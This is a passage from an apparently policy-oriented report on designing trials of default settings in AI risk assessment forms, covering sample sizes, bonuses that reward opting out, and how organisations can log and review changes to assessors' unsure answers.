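If one form keeps 60% of doubtful obligations and another keeps 50%, the trial needs about 385 unsure answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

The test needs more answers if each assessor gives several, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each assessor answers ten doubtful questions and the correlation between answers from the same assessor is 0.1, the number of answers needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 732 per group. That requires 74 assessors per group, or 296 for all four forms.

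Measuring missed obligations requires still more answers, because an assessor can miss an obligation only where it applies. If only a third of the doubtful obligations apply, detecting a fall in the share missed from 50% to 40% requires about 1,155 answers per group, before the adjustment for repeated answers. The researchers could reduce this number by choosing cases where more of the obligations apply.

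A trial would need about 50 independent answers per group to detect a true difference of 27 points, and about 20,000 per group to detect one of 1.4 points. The typical group in the nudge units' trials had 10,006 people, so only a government or a very large company might be able to detect an effect as small as 1.4 points. A trial with 385 answers per group could still rule out a large effect.

### Paying people to find less

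The trial should also test what happens when assessors gain from finding fewer risks. Half of the people using each form could receive a flat fee, and the other half a bonus for every obligation they leave out. If the overdraft evidence applies to AI risk assessments, the gap between the inclusion and exclusion forms should be smaller among people offered the bonus.

The bonus would show whether a modest reward is enough to weaken the default, although a few pounds can't reproduce the effect of a manager's disappointment, a delayed launch or the fear of losing a promotion. The trial could also require half of the people offered the bonus to name an approver for each opt-out, to see whether this restores the default's effect.

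Testing whether pressure weakens a default takes a larger sample than testing the default alone. If the difference between inclusion and exclusion is 10 points without the bonus and zero with it, detecting that change would take about 777 answers in each of four groups (two forms, each with and without the bonus). That is roughly four times the total needed to test the default alone.

### What an organisation can log now

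An organisation can collect evidence without waiting for a trial. Its form can save every unsure answer that someone later changes to "yes", "no" or "not applicable", along with who changed it, what evidence they gave and how many days remained before launch. The form should save all three kinds of change because the number of changes to "no" means little by itself.

Suppose assessors gave 100 unsure answers last year and later changed 40 to "no" and 10 to "yes". The imbalance could be legitimate if two-thirds of the doubtful obligations never applied. It would be more suspicious if 30 of the 40 changes to "no" were made in the two weeks before launch and cited no new document. But a supplier may have sent its test report late and the assessor may have forgotten to attach it, so a reviewer should ask before assuming pressure.

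The reviewer also needs to check whether the evidence supports the new answer. Hospitals already check prescriptions in a similar way. In *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field*, an investigator compared the reason doctors had selected for an antibiotic with their notes from the same visit. A reviewer of AI assessments could take a random sample of changed answers and compare each cited document with the assessor's account of it.

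The share of unsure answers is also worth tracking. If it falls from 30% to 10% soon after the organisation introduces an inclusion default, assessors may have become better informed or learned to hide their doubts. Hiding is more likely if "no" and "not applicable" answers together rise by the same amount and nobody has supplied new evidence. Managers can make hiding worse by using the log to punish people for admitting doubt.

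The log should also record waivers, decisions that a system is out of scope, and projects that never reached the form. Otherwise, a fall in one kind of opt-out could look like success even if other kinds rose, as it might have in California if officials had counted only personal-belief exemptions.

A large organisation can run something close to an experiment by introducing the inclusion default in a few departments at a time, in random order, and comparing those that have switched with those still waiting. A company with ten assessments a year has too few for this, but a regulator or central agency could combine the logs of many organisations. The Australian Government will be well placed to do this once its agencies assess every AI use that its policy covers.
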